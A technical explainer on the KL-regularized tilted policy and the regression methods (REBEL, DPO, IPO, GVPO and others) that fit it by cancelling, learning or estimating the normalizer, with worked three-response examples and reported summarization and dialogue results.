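# Fitting the KL-regularized optimal policy by regressing log-probability ratios on rewards

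## The tilted policy and its normalizing constant

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from people, from a second model that imitates people's judgments, or from a program that checks whether an answer is correct. Too much of this training damages the model, so the standard method adds a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. The best trade-off between score and penalty has an exact formula. Each answer's new probability is its probability under the old model multiplied by the exponential of its score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

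Most training algorithms never use that formula. They approach the optimum by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and the algorithm scores them and then makes a small update to the model. IPO, REBEL, DRO, SPPO and their successors from 2025 and 2026 instead treat the formula as an equation that the trained model should satisfy, and fit it by least squares. This is difficult because the rescaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to one depends on every answer the model could give, and there are too many to sum over. Much of the difference between these methods is in how they handle that factor.

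### Policies, rewards and the penalty

A prompt x is the text that goes into the model, and a response y is the complete text that comes out. The model generates a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over complete responses to a prompt. Because the log of a product is a sum of logs, one pass through the model gives log π(y|x) for any response as a sum over its tokens, whether or not the model generated it.

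The reward r(x,y) is a single number for the quality of response y to prompt x. The reference policy π_ref is the model that training must stay close to. Usually it is the policy at the start of training, though some methods work in rounds and use the previous round's policy. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

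The bracket is the log-ratio, which is positive for responses that the new policy makes more likely than the reference did and negative for those it makes less likely. KL averages the log-ratio over the responses that π itself produces. It is zero when the two policies agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is also asymmetric, because it penalizes π heavily for producing responses that the reference almost never would, but only lightly for dropping some that were likely under the reference.

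Training then aims to maximize, for each prompt,

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) r(x,y) − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

where the temperature β > 0 is the price, in units of reward, of one unit of KL. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) places this problem at the heart of several alignment techniques. The penalty itself is older than today's chat models; Jaques and colleagues called the approach "conservative fine-tuning" in 2017.

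*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-reward response. This would happen even with a flawless reward and unlimited exploration, so the penalty does more than guard against a bad reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) notes that the penalty also keeps the policy near the responses on which a learned reward model is accurate.

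### Deriving the tilted policy

The optimum takes only algebra. Put the reward and the penalty under one sum:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y|x) · [r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Since r = β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ_y π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β))]

This looks almost like a KL divergence, except that the quantities in the denominator do not add up to one. Call their sum the normalizer,

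Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

and divide by it to get a proper distribution, the tilted policy:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Replacing the denominator by Z(x) π*(y|x) splits the logarithm in two, and because π adds up to one, the part with Z(x) comes out of the sum:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*)

The policy π appears only in the last term, which is never positive and is zero only when π = π*. So the tilted policy is the unique maximizer, and the best attainable value is V(x) = β log Z(x), the normalizer converted into units of reward. The derivation is essentially the one in the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues, but the result is older. *REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) takes it from work by Ziebart and colleagues in 2008.

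The last equation holds for every policy, not just the best one. Any π, however poor, falls short of the optimum by exactly β · KL(π‖π*), an identity that *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) states as a formula for regret. (One caveat: the maximum is over all distributions. A neural network with a fixed number of weights may be unable to represent π*, in which case the best it can do under J is to get close in this particular KL.)

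Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with π_ref as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence and π* as the posterior. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models. One can accept the reading without that conclusion, since the algebra is the same under either description. They concede that the Bayesian view gives little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It is useful here mainly because it separates the question of which distribution one wants from the question of how to get a network to match it.

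### Three responses, worked through

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and that β = 1.

| Response | π_ref | Reward | π_ref × exp(reward) | π* | Log-ratio of π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 3.137, so log Z = 1.143, and dividing the column by Z gives π*. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.9 and no penalty, so its J is 0.9. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of log(1/0.2) = 1.609, so its J is 0.391. The tilted policy has an average reward of 1.375 and a penalty of 0.232, so its J is 1.143, which necessarily equals log Z.

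Response A's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.433, even though its reward of 1 is above the reference policy's average of 0.9. A response gains probability only if its reward exceeds V(x), which is 1.143 here and is never below the average reward. How far V(x) lies above the average depends on β. At β = 10, the penalty dominates, V(x) is 0.925, and π* hardly differs from π_ref. At β = 0.1, V(x) is 1.839, much closer to the maximum reward of 2, and C gets more than 99.9 percent of the probability.

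Adding 5 to all three rewards would not change π*. Z and every term in the fourth column would be multiplied by exp(5), which cancels when each term is divided by Z. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that rewards have the same tilted policy if they differ only by an amount that depends only on the prompt, so the absolute level of the reward affects only the normalizer.

Methods that work in rounds apply the tilt repeatedly. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, analyze one such scheme, policy mirror descent, in which each round's result becomes the next round's reference. With an unchanged reward and exact updates, the exponents add, so two rounds at β = 1 give the example the same probabilities as one round at β = 0.5, (0.248, 0.020, 0.732). Enough rounds push nearly all the probability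 onto C, so a penalty for moving away from the previous policy slows the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe but does not rule it out.

### The log-ratio identity

Take logarithms of the formula for π* and multiply by β:

β · [log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − β log Z(x)

In the example, the log-ratios in the last column of the table are 1 − 1.143, 0 − 1.143 and 2 − 1.143. Every regression method in the family uses this identity. The left side takes one pass through each of two networks to compute, and the right side is the reward minus a number that is the same for every response to the prompt.

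The identity becomes a training loss when we replace π* with the trainable policy π, square the difference between the two sides, and average over a set of responses. The tilted policy makes every squared difference zero. Because the identity holds for each response, the responses can come from any sampling distribution μ, such as the current policy, an older checkpoint, or a dataset of human-written text. By contrast, updates in reinforcement learning algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) estimate an average over the current policy's own responses, so they need fresh samples or corrections for stale ones. However, the squared loss directly constrains the policy only on the sampled responses, and the fact that π* has zero loss does not by itself show that it is the only policy that does.

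### Why nobody computes the normalizer exactly

Z(x) is quick to compute for three responses, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and responses of just 100 tokens, the sum has 10^500 terms, and each needs its own reward. The number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the response. We also can't skip training and draw responses from π* directly because, as *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) observes, direct sampling is not available when the normalizer is intractable.

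Z(x) is a very large sum, but it is also the mean of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses from the reference policy, and a mean can often be estimated from a modest sample. At small β, however, the exponential can make a few rare, high-reward responses supply nearly all of the mean, and a sample that misses them gives a badly wrong estimate. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that a usable estimate takes about 10^40 samples if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1. The number depends on the reward distribution and β, and Z(x) is much easier to estimate when rewards can only be 0 or 1, provided the reference policy occasionally earns a 1.

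A survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), puts the choice as approximating the normalizer or eliminating it. In finer detail there are four ways round:

- Cancel it: subtract the identity for one response from the identity for another response to the same prompt, and β log Z(x) drops out, which is how REBEL works.
- Learn it: train a second network to output V(x) alongside the policy, as Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024) do in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, the paper that introduced DRO (direct reward optimisation).
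- Estimate it: draw several responses per prompt from the reference policy and average exp(r/β) before the regression starts, as Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025) do in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*.
- Replace it by a constant: SPPO, from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, uses win rates as rewards and sets V(x) to one half for every prompt.

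### Preference data and the DPO loss

So far the reward has been a known number. Often the data hold only comparisons: a person saw two responses to the same prompt and picked one. The usual bridge from comparisons to rewards is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that y beats y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

p(y ≻ y′|x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

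Chess ratings work on the same principle, so *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) describes the reward in this model as an Elo score. In the example, C beats A with probability σ(1) = 0.731 and beats B with probability σ(2) = 0.881.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, combines this model with the log-ratio identity. Solve the identity for the reward and substitute it into Bradley–Terry. The two copies of β log Z(x) cancel, and what remains is a probability for each comparison in terms of the policy alone. Maximum likelihood then gives the loss for a comparison in which y_w won and y_l lost:

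−log σ(β · [log-ratio of y_w − log-ratio of y_l])

DPO thus cancels the normalizer by the same subtraction as REBEL, but it fits the difference of log-ratios by logistic regression instead of least squares. If Bradley–Terry holds and comparisons are plentiful, the tilted policy minimizes both losses. For the pair C and A, let d be the difference between their log-ratios, which is 0.857 + 0.143 = 1 under the tilted policy. When the rewards are known, the squared loss is (d − 1)², which is zero at d = 1. The average DPO loss is 0.693 when the policy equals the reference and falls to a minimum of 0.582 at d = 1. It stays above zero because some of the comparisons contradict each other. A single comparison isn't enough to determine d = 1, because each one that C wins favors a larger d without limit, and only the 27 percent that A wins keep the minimum at 1.

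## Cancelling the normalizer with two responses

The log-ratio identity holds for every response to a prompt, and each time it contains the same unknown number, β log Z(x). Write it out for two responses y and y′ to one prompt, subtract, and that number drops out:

β · [log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − log(π*(y′|x) / π_ref(y′|x))] = r(x,y) − r(x,y′)

What remains takes four log-probabilities and two rewards to compute. The price is a second response to every prompt.

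In the three-response example, where β = 1, C's log-ratio of 0.857 exceeds A's of −0.143 by 1, the same amount by which C's reward exceeds A's. A's log-ratio also exceeds B's of −1.143 by 1, again matching the difference in rewards. These two differences determine the whole policy. The A–C difference gives π(C)/π(A) = (0.2/0.5) · e = 1.087, and the A–B difference gives π(B)/π(A) = (0.3/0.5) / e = 0.221. Since the three probabilities sum to one, π(A) = 1/(1 + 1.087 + 0.221) = 0.433, and the other two follow from the ratios.

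That calculation did not use Z. Because a language model's probabilities add up to one by construction, the constant that the subtraction removed can have only one value. We can recover it from any response by subtracting β times the log-ratio from the reward, which for A gives 1 + 0.143 = 1.143.

### REBEL's loss and its rounds

REBEL turns the subtracted identity into a squared loss. For one pair of responses it is

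( β · [log(π(y|x) / π_t(y|x)) − log(π(y′|x) / π_t(y′|x))] − [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] )²

Here π_t is the policy at the start of round t, and it plays the part of the reference policy. Gao and colleagues write 1/η where this formula has β and call η a learning rate, since a small β allows a large change per round. Each round has four steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts. For each one, draw y from π_t and y′ from a base distribution, which can be π_t again or a fixed dataset such as human-written answers.
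2. Score both responses.
3. Store their log-probabilities under π_t and run gradient descent on the average loss over the batch.
4. Make the result π_{t+1} and return to step 1.

PPO, the standard alternative, usually keeps four large networks in memory: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value network that predicts future reward. REBEL drops the value network and PPO's clipping rule, which cuts off the update for any response whose probability has changed too much.

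In their language experiments with β = 1, Gao and colleagues keep repeated rounds from collapsing onto the single best response with a second penalty inside the reward. If RM(x,y) is the reward model's score and π_0 the model before any of this training, the reward in round t is

r_t(x,y) = RM(x,y) − γ · log(π_t(y|x) / π_0(y|x))

with γ = 0.05. This changes where the rounds lead. Under exact fitting, each round multiplies the log-ratio between the current policy and π_0 by (1 − γ/β) and adds RM/β, plus a constant for the prompt. The process settles where that log-ratio equals RM/γ plus a constant, which is the tilted policy of the original model at temperature γ. So γ decides the destination and β only the speed. With β = 1, an exact round would close 5 percent of the remaining gap.

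### The pair loss is a variance

Define the residual of a response as e(x,y) = β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y). The loss on a pair is then the squared difference between two residuals. If both responses are independent draws from the same sampling distribution μ, expanding the square gives

E[(e(x,y) − e(x,y′))²] = 2E[e²] − 2(E[e])² = 2 · Var_μ(e)

The average loss is twice the variance of the residual, so adding a constant to every residual does not change it. In the example, with the policy still at the reference and μ = π_ref, the residuals of A, B and C are −1, 0 and −2, and their variance is 0.49. Of all pairs, 30 percent contain A and B, 20 percent contain A and C, and 12 percent contain B and C, with squared errors of 1, 1 and 4. The other 38 percent contain the same response twice and contribute nothing. The average loss is therefore 0.98, twice the variance. Under the tilted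 policy, all three residuals equal −1.143, so the variance is zero.

The residual also equals β log(π/π*) minus β log Z(x), so the average loss is 2β² · Var_μ(log(π/π*)). Before REBEL, Nüsken and Richter (2020) introduced the variance of a log-ratio as a measure of distance between distributions in *Solving high-dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs using neural networks*, and named it the log-variance divergence. They wanted to steer random processes, for instance to simulate molecular transitions that almost never happen on their own. Their target, like π*, was a reference distribution reweighted by an exponential, with a normalizing constant they could not compute. They compared the variance with a squared loss that treats the constant as a trainable parameter. The two lead to the same algorithm with unlimited samples and the best value of the constant, but having to learn the constant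 could slow convergence considerably.

Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020), in *VarGrad*, applied the idea to variational inference, which approximates a Bayesian posterior with a simpler distribution. They proved that if the samples are drawn from π itself and held fixed, the gradient of half the log-variance with respect to the policy's weights is exactly the gradient of KL(π‖π*). The penalized reward J(π) equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π‖π*), so when both of REBEL's responses come from π_t, the first gradient of its squared loss in each round is −4β times the gradient of J. Gradient descent on the loss therefore starts in the same direction as gradient ascent on the penalized reward, which is what ordinary reinforcement learning does.

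The two gradients differ after the first update, because the policy has changed since it generated the batch. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) shows that, when the normalizer is known, the regression gradient is the gradient of J without the factor π(y|x)/μ(y|x) in each response's contribution. Importance-weighted methods need that factor to correct for stale samples, but it can become enormous for long responses, which is why PPO clips it. The regression doesn't need the factor because its solution is π* for any μ that covers the responses, provided the network can represent π*.

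Zhang also derives the variance by leaving the normalizer in the squared loss as a free number c for each prompt and choosing the c that minimizes the loss. This c is the average reward under μ plus β · KL(μ‖π), and the minimum loss is the variance of the residual. In the example, c is 0.9 when training starts, which is the average reward, and reaches log Z = 1.143 when the policy reaches π*. Cancelling the normalizer is therefore equivalent to refitting c exactly at every step, without storing it as a parameter.

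All this assumes that both responses come from one distribution. If y comes from π_t and y′ from a dataset μ, the average loss has three parts, which Gao and colleagues derive on the way to their regret bound:

Var_{π_t}(e) + Var_μ(e) + (E_{π_t}[e] − E_μ[e])²

Without the last part, a policy could fit the model's own responses with one constant and the dataset's responses with another, so the probability of the dataset's responses relative to the model's own would be undetermined.

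### From pairs to groups

Nothing restricts the method to two responses. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *GVPO*, draw k responses to each prompt, subtract the group's average residual ē from each one, and minimize the sum of (e_i − ē)². The name stands for group variance policy optimization. Centring on the mean turns out to be the same as comparing every pair:

Σ_i (e_i − ē)² = (1/k) · Σ_{i<j} (e_i − e_j)²

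For k = 2, the right side is half of REBEL's loss. At the reference policy, a group with one each of A, B and C has residuals −1, 0 and −2. Their mean is −1, so the left side is 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. The squared differences for the three pairs are 1, 1 and 4, so the right side is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. With eight responses, one pass over the group covers all 28 pairs.

GVPO's derivation begins with the gradient. Most post-training methods update a model by a weighted sum of the gradients of log π(y_i|x), and differ in the weights. If the weights within a group add up to zero, any constant shared by the whole group cancels, β log Z(x) included. GVPO's weight for response i is

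(r_i − average r) − β · (log-ratio_i − average log-ratio)

When a round begins, all log-ratios are zero and the weight is the reward minus the group average. GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which DeepSeek used for its reasoning model R1, divides this same quantity by the group's standard deviation. GVPO's weight shrinks as the policy fits the rewards, reaches zero when the log-ratios match them, and changes sign if the policy overshoots. This gives the loss a stopping point that the advantage term in GRPO lacks.

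The subtraction is useless with only one response. Zhang notes that a group of one has zero loss under every policy, since a single number always equals its own mean. This is an obstacle for agents that use tools, because one episode can take minutes and a second attempt at the same task doubles the compute.

When it is practical to sample several responses per prompt, the centred loss also works for distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In *GVPO++*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2026) recast the student's objective as a penalized reward. If β = 1 and the reward is the teacher's log-ratio to the reference policy, the tilted policy is the teacher. Because the loss uses only the probabilities of complete responses, the two models can use different tokenizers, which is difficult with distillation methods that compare next-token probabilities.

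### What one round of REBEL computes

If the regression fits every pair of responses to every prompt exactly, β times the log-ratio equals the reward plus a number that depends only on the prompt. Then π_{t+1} is π_t multiplied by exp(reward/β) and renormalized, which is one exact step of the policy mirror descent described earlier. With exact steps, the average reward rises every round, and after T rounds its gap from the best attainable is at most of order 1/T, with a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible responses. In the example, where the best reward is 2, the gap falls from 1.1 at the reference policy to 0.625, 0.288 and 0.117 after one, two and three rounds at β = 1.

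Gao and colleagues call accuracy on every response an extremely strong condition. Their regret bound requires only a small average error and coverage of the comparison policy.

Their other reading of the algorithm concerns a single step of the regression. Let g(y) be the gradient of log π_t(y|x) with respect to the network's weights. For a small change δ in the weights, the log-ratio of y is roughly g(y) · δ, and the REBEL loss becomes an ordinary linear regression:

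( β · [g(y) − g(y′)] · δ − [r(x,y) − r(x,y′)] )²

Replacing a model by its linear approximation and solving the resulting least-squares problem exactly is a Gauss–Newton step. When both responses come from π_t, the average of g is zero, the cross terms vanish, and the solution is

δ = (1/β) · F⁻¹ · E[g(y) r(x,y)]

where F, the Fisher information matrix, is the average of g(y) g(y)ᵀ. This is the natural policy gradient that Kakade proposed in 2001. An ordinary gradient step is short or long in terms of the weights, although a tiny change in some weights can transform the policy while a large change in others does nothing. Multiplying by F⁻¹ measures the step by how much the policy's probabilities change.

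With a finite batch, the average on the right becomes the average of

½ · [g(y)(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) + g(y′)(r(x,y′) − r(x,y))]

REBEL uses only the difference between the two rewards, so each reward serves as a baseline for the other. Reinforcement learning algorithms often subtract a baseline to make gradient estimates less noisy, and PPO trains its value network largely for this purpose. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a simpler policy-gradient method, also gets its baseline from the other responses, but it does not multiply the gradient by F⁻¹.

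For a network with billions of weights, F has billions of rows and columns, so inverting it is impractical. REBEL instead runs the AdamW optimizer on the original loss, with four passes over each batch in the summarization experiment. A well-solved regression would end up at the natural gradient update, but the first update within a round still follows the ordinary policy gradient. The theory does not determine how much of the natural gradient's advantage remains, which depends on how far each regression gets.

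### The 2024 summarization results

Gao and colleagues tested REBEL on the TL;DR dataset, in which a model summarizes Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens. They trained Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, starting from versions fine-tuned on human summaries (SFT below) and using a reward model of the same size for each. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries of 600 test posts with summaries written by people. The win rate is the percentage of posts for which GPT-4 chose the model's summary, averaged over three training runs.

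| Method | 1.4B: win rate | Reward score | KL | 2.8B: win rate | Reward score | KL | 6.9B: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.9 | −0.51 | – | 28.2 | −0.38 | – | 45.2 |
| DPO | 42.7 | 0.10 | 29.6 | 53.7 | 2.40 | 64.3 | 68.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 47.2 | 1.73 | 29.7 | 63.1 | 2.37 | 28.1 | – |
| PPO | 51.7 | 1.74 | 29.3 | 67.4 | 2.37 | 27.2 | 77.6 |
| REBEL | 55.1 | 1.84 | 32.6 | 70.2 | 2.44 | 29.0 | 78.1 |

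REBEL has the highest win rate at every size. It leads PPO by 3.4 points at 1.4B and 2.8 points at 2.8B, about twice the spread between runs or slightly more. It also moved further from the starting model than PPO did, so part of its higher reward score may reflect a looser penalty. At 6.9B the lead is nearly gone, and the PPO figure there comes from another group's experiments, as do the figures for RLOO, which scored 74.2 with two responses per prompt and 77.9 with four. Gao and colleagues attribute REBEL's advantage over RLOO to the Fisher matrix, but a comparison across laboratories can't isolate that effect.

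Iterative DPO is the closest control. Like REBEL, it samples pairs from the current policy in rounds, but it keeps only which response scored higher and fits that label with the logistic loss. It trails REBEL by 7 to 8 points. The two methods differ in both the loss and the information in the target, so the gap can't be attributed to squared loss alone. The case for REBEL over PPO was also partly about efficiency. At 2.8B parameters, REBEL ran faster and used less memory than either PPO or RLOO with four responses.

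A smaller experiment comparing REBEL with APA (advantage-induced policy alignment) bears more directly on the normalizer. APA, a 2023 method from Zhu and colleagues, also fits log-ratios by least squares but treats the normalizer as approximately constant. With the same 7-billion-parameter chat model, reward model and prompts, REBEL scored 8.06 to APA's 7.43 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions that GPT-4 grades out of ten. On AlpacaEval 2.0, REBEL won 17.3 percent of comparisons to APA's 14.7 percent after a correction for answer length, but 12.8 percent to APA's 14.2 percent without the correction. These results mildly support cancelling the normalizer over treating it as approximately constant. The models and judges are long out of date, so the results matter now as evidence of how the methods compared in 2024.

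### Conversations with several turns

The same group, Gao, Zhan and colleagues, soon extended the subtraction to dialogue in *Regressing the Relative Future* (2024). The paper started from a weakness in how developers applied REBEL and DPO to conversations, training only the last reply and taking the earlier turns from a dataset. In use, the model has to continue conversations that its own replies have shaped, and these can look quite different from the ones in the dataset.

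REFUEL runs a conversation between the current policy and a simulated user, stops at a randomly chosen turn, and samples two replies from the policy. It then continues both conversations to the end and scores each as a whole. As in REBEL, the loss regresses the difference between the replies' log-ratios on the difference between the final scores. The normalizer now depends on the whole conversation up to the chosen turn, which the two replies share, so it still cancels.

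A final score is a noisy measure of a reply because it also depends a lot on what the user and the model write afterwards. Squared loss is minimized by the average of the target, so with enough data the log-ratios still fit the expected difference in final score, though the loss stays above zero even for a perfect policy. Subtraction also makes the fit easier for a limited network, because the policy has to represent only how much better one reply is than another, not how well the conversation is going overall. Gao and colleagues construct a case in which a simple policy class fits these differences perfectly, while the same features predict the expected scores themselves with a mean squared error of 1.

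In the REFUEL experiments, Llama-3-8B-it was trained with the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 playing the user, and GPT-4 compared the results with the untrained 8B model over five turns. REBEL trained on the last turn of stored conversations, with stored replies, won 46.7 percent of comparisons, worse than no training. Generating new replies to the stored conversations raised this to 51.5 percent, and generating new conversations as well raised it to 54.2. REFUEL, which also trains the earlier turns, reached 56.6 percent after its second round. DPO won 45.8, 51.6 and 53.7 percent in the same three last-turn setups. Changing the source of the data therefore changed the win rate by about eight points, while switching between REBEL's loss and DPO's changed it by at most one.

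REFUEL's 8B model also beat the 70B model at turns four and five, by 57.2 to 53.0 and 58.6 to 55.4. These leads are narrow, since each figure comes from 500 dialogues and has a standard error of about two points. The 70B model was still ahead over all five turns, 61.2 to 56.6, mostly because its opening replies were far better.

In 2025, much of the same group (Brantley and colleagues) introduced optimal-advantage regression, which estimates V(x) in advance instead of cancelling the normalizer by subtraction.

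## Fitting win rates from binary labels: IPO

REBEL needs a numerical reward for both responses, while DPO needs only comparisons but relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Azar and colleagues' method, IPO (identity preference optimization), fits comparisons by least squares without the Bradley–Terry model or a separate reward model. Like REBEL, it regresses the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, but its target is the same number for every labelled pair. With suitable data, the policy that minimizes this loss is still a tilted policy, with each response's win rate as its reward.

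### The ΨPO objective

Let p(y ≻ y′) be the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. (The prompt x is fixed throughout, so the formulas below omit it.) IPO belongs to a family of objectives called ΨPO:

maximize E_{y∼π, y′∼μ}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))] − β · KL(π‖π_ref)

Here y comes from the policy, its opponent y′ comes from the sampling distribution μ, and Ψ (the Greek letter psi) is any non-decreasing function that turns a probability of winning into a score. Averaging the score over opponents gives a number that depends on y alone:

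g(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[Ψ(p(y ≻ y′))]

The objective is then the usual penalized reward with g as the reward, so its maximizer is the tilted policy for g.

Suppose Ψ is the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)). Under Bradley–Terry, Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) = r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is r(y) minus the average reward under μ. Subtracting this constant doesn't change the tilted policy, so the optimum is the same as for DPO and for standard RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), which trains a reward model on comparisons and then maximizes the penalized reward.

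### Why log-odds can overpower the penalty

Raising a preference probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 0.41 to its log-odds, while raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.31. The log-odds are infinite at a probability of 1, so if y always beats y′, the gap between their rewards is infinite and π*(y′) is zero at every β. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it is still finite, at β log(1/π_ref(y)), when the policy puts all its probability on y.

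Few real preferences are unanimous, but a small sample of labels often makes them look that way. If 80 percent of people prefer y, three labels will all favor y about half the time, and a single label is always unanimous. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) warns against inferring a preference probability of 1 from such data. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) shows that, for datasets with two responses and one label per prompt, the exact minimizers of the DPO loss do not depend on the reference policy. It attributes the reference policy's influence in practice to early stopping and other implicit limits on training.

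Standard RLHF uses the same log-odds but overfits less. Azar and colleagues suggest this is because developers regularize the reward model, so it underfits the extreme labels and its rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this safeguard.

### The win rate as a reward

IPO takes the identity function, Ψ(q) = q. The reward is then the win rate against μ:

w(y) = E_{y′∼μ}[p(y ≻ y′)]

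Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the odds of one response against another can differ from their value under the reference policy by at most a factor of e^(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The KL penalty therefore always constrains the policy, although a small β still permits a nearly deterministic one.

In the three-response example, with μ = π_ref and Bradley–Terry preferences, the win rates of A, B and C are 0.523, 0.308 and 0.730. At β = 1, these win rates give the policy (0.506, 0.245, 0.249), whereas the original rewards gave (0.433, 0.096, 0.471). B and C differ by two units of reward but only 0.42 in win rate, so the same β keeps the policy much closer to π_ref under IPO.

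Win rates are also well defined when preferences are cyclic and no set of rewards could explain them. When μ is uniform, they amount to a Borda count, an election method where each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, prove that IPO with uniformly sampled pairs multiplies the reference probabilities by the exponential of scaled Borda scores. They checked their results in the proof language Lean.

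IPO shares the Borda count's well-known weakness of sometimes ranking another response above one that wins every head-to-head comparison. Suppose X beats both Y and Z 55 percent of the time, while Y beats Z 99 percent of the time. Against a uniform μ, X has a win rate of 0.533 and Y has 0.647, so IPO favors Y. The order reverses if Z makes up less than about a tenth of the samples. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that no single μ avoids the problem for all possible preferences. But for any particular set of preferences in which one response beats all the others, some μ ranks it first. Under Bradley–Terry, changing μ changes the gaps between win rates but not their order.

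### How one label replaces two win rates

Write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of y and h(y,y′) for ℓ(y) − ℓ(y′). With w as the reward, the subtracted identity makes h equal to the difference in win rates divided by β, so the squared loss is

E_{y,y′∼μ}[(h(y,y′) − [w(y) − w(y′)]/β)²]

This is REBEL's loss with win rates as rewards, divided by β². To use it directly, we would have to compare every response with many opponents, and a typical dataset compares each response only once. IPO therefore replaces the whole difference w(y) − w(y′) with a label I, which is 1 if y won the comparison and 0 if it lost:

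E_{y,y′∼μ}[(h(y,y′) − I/β)²]

At first sight this looks wrong. In the example, C's win rate exceeds A's by 0.207, but the label for C against A averages 0.731. With A listed first, the two numbers are −0.207 and 0.269. The targets disagree for each pair, and yet the two losses differ only by a constant that does not involve π. The proof by Azar and colleagues has three steps:

1. Write t for either target before the division by β, and expand the square into h² − 2ht/β + t²/β². The first term is the same in both losses and the last does not depend on the policy. Only the average of h · t has to agree.
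2. For t = w(y) − w(y′), multiplying out h · t gives four products. Two of them pair a response's log-ratio with its own win rate, and each averages to E[ℓw]. The other two pair one response's log-ratio with the other's win rate. Since the draws are independent, each of these averages to E[ℓ] · E[w], and E[w] is one half because two draws from the same distribution are equally likely to win. The total is 2E[ℓw] − E[ℓ].
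3. For t = I, the average is E[ℓ(y)I] − E[ℓ(y′)I]. If we hold y fixed, the label averages to w(y) over its opponents, so the first part is E[ℓw]. If we hold y′ fixed, the label averages to 1 − w(y′), because it is 1 when y′ loses. The second part is therefore E[ℓ] − E[ℓw], and the difference is again 2E[ℓw] − E[ℓ].

Hu and colleagues point out that the substitution works because the reward is the win rate, and that it generally fails for other rewards. Binary labels average to the preference probability, so they can't replace a nonlinear function of that probability, such as the log-odds.

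### One target for every labelled pair

Which response comes first in a comparison is arbitrary, so each label supplies two terms. With the winner first the label is 1, and with the loser first it is 0. If h now stands for the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's, the average of the two squared errors is

½ · [(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + 1/(4β²)

Using both orders reduces the variance of the estimated loss. Dropping the constant leaves the loss that developers actually run:

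(h − 1/(2β))²

IPO's loss is the loss REBEL would have if every winner's reward were half a point above the loser's. The target does not depend on how clearly the winner was better, on the prompt, or on the reference policy.

Regressing on this constant can still recover win rates because people disagree. Over many labels for one pair, the target is +1/(2β) when y wins and −1/(2β) when it loses, so it averages (p − ½)/β. At β = 1, the average is 0.231 for C over A, 0.231 for A over B and 0.381 for C over B. No policy can match all three, since its first two differences must add up to the third, but the first two targets add up to 0.462. When the pairs are independent draws from μ, least squares gives 0.207, 0.215 and 0.421, which are the differences in win rate. The loss at this optimum is above zero, both because labels for the same pair conflict and because the average targets for different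 pairs are inconsistent.

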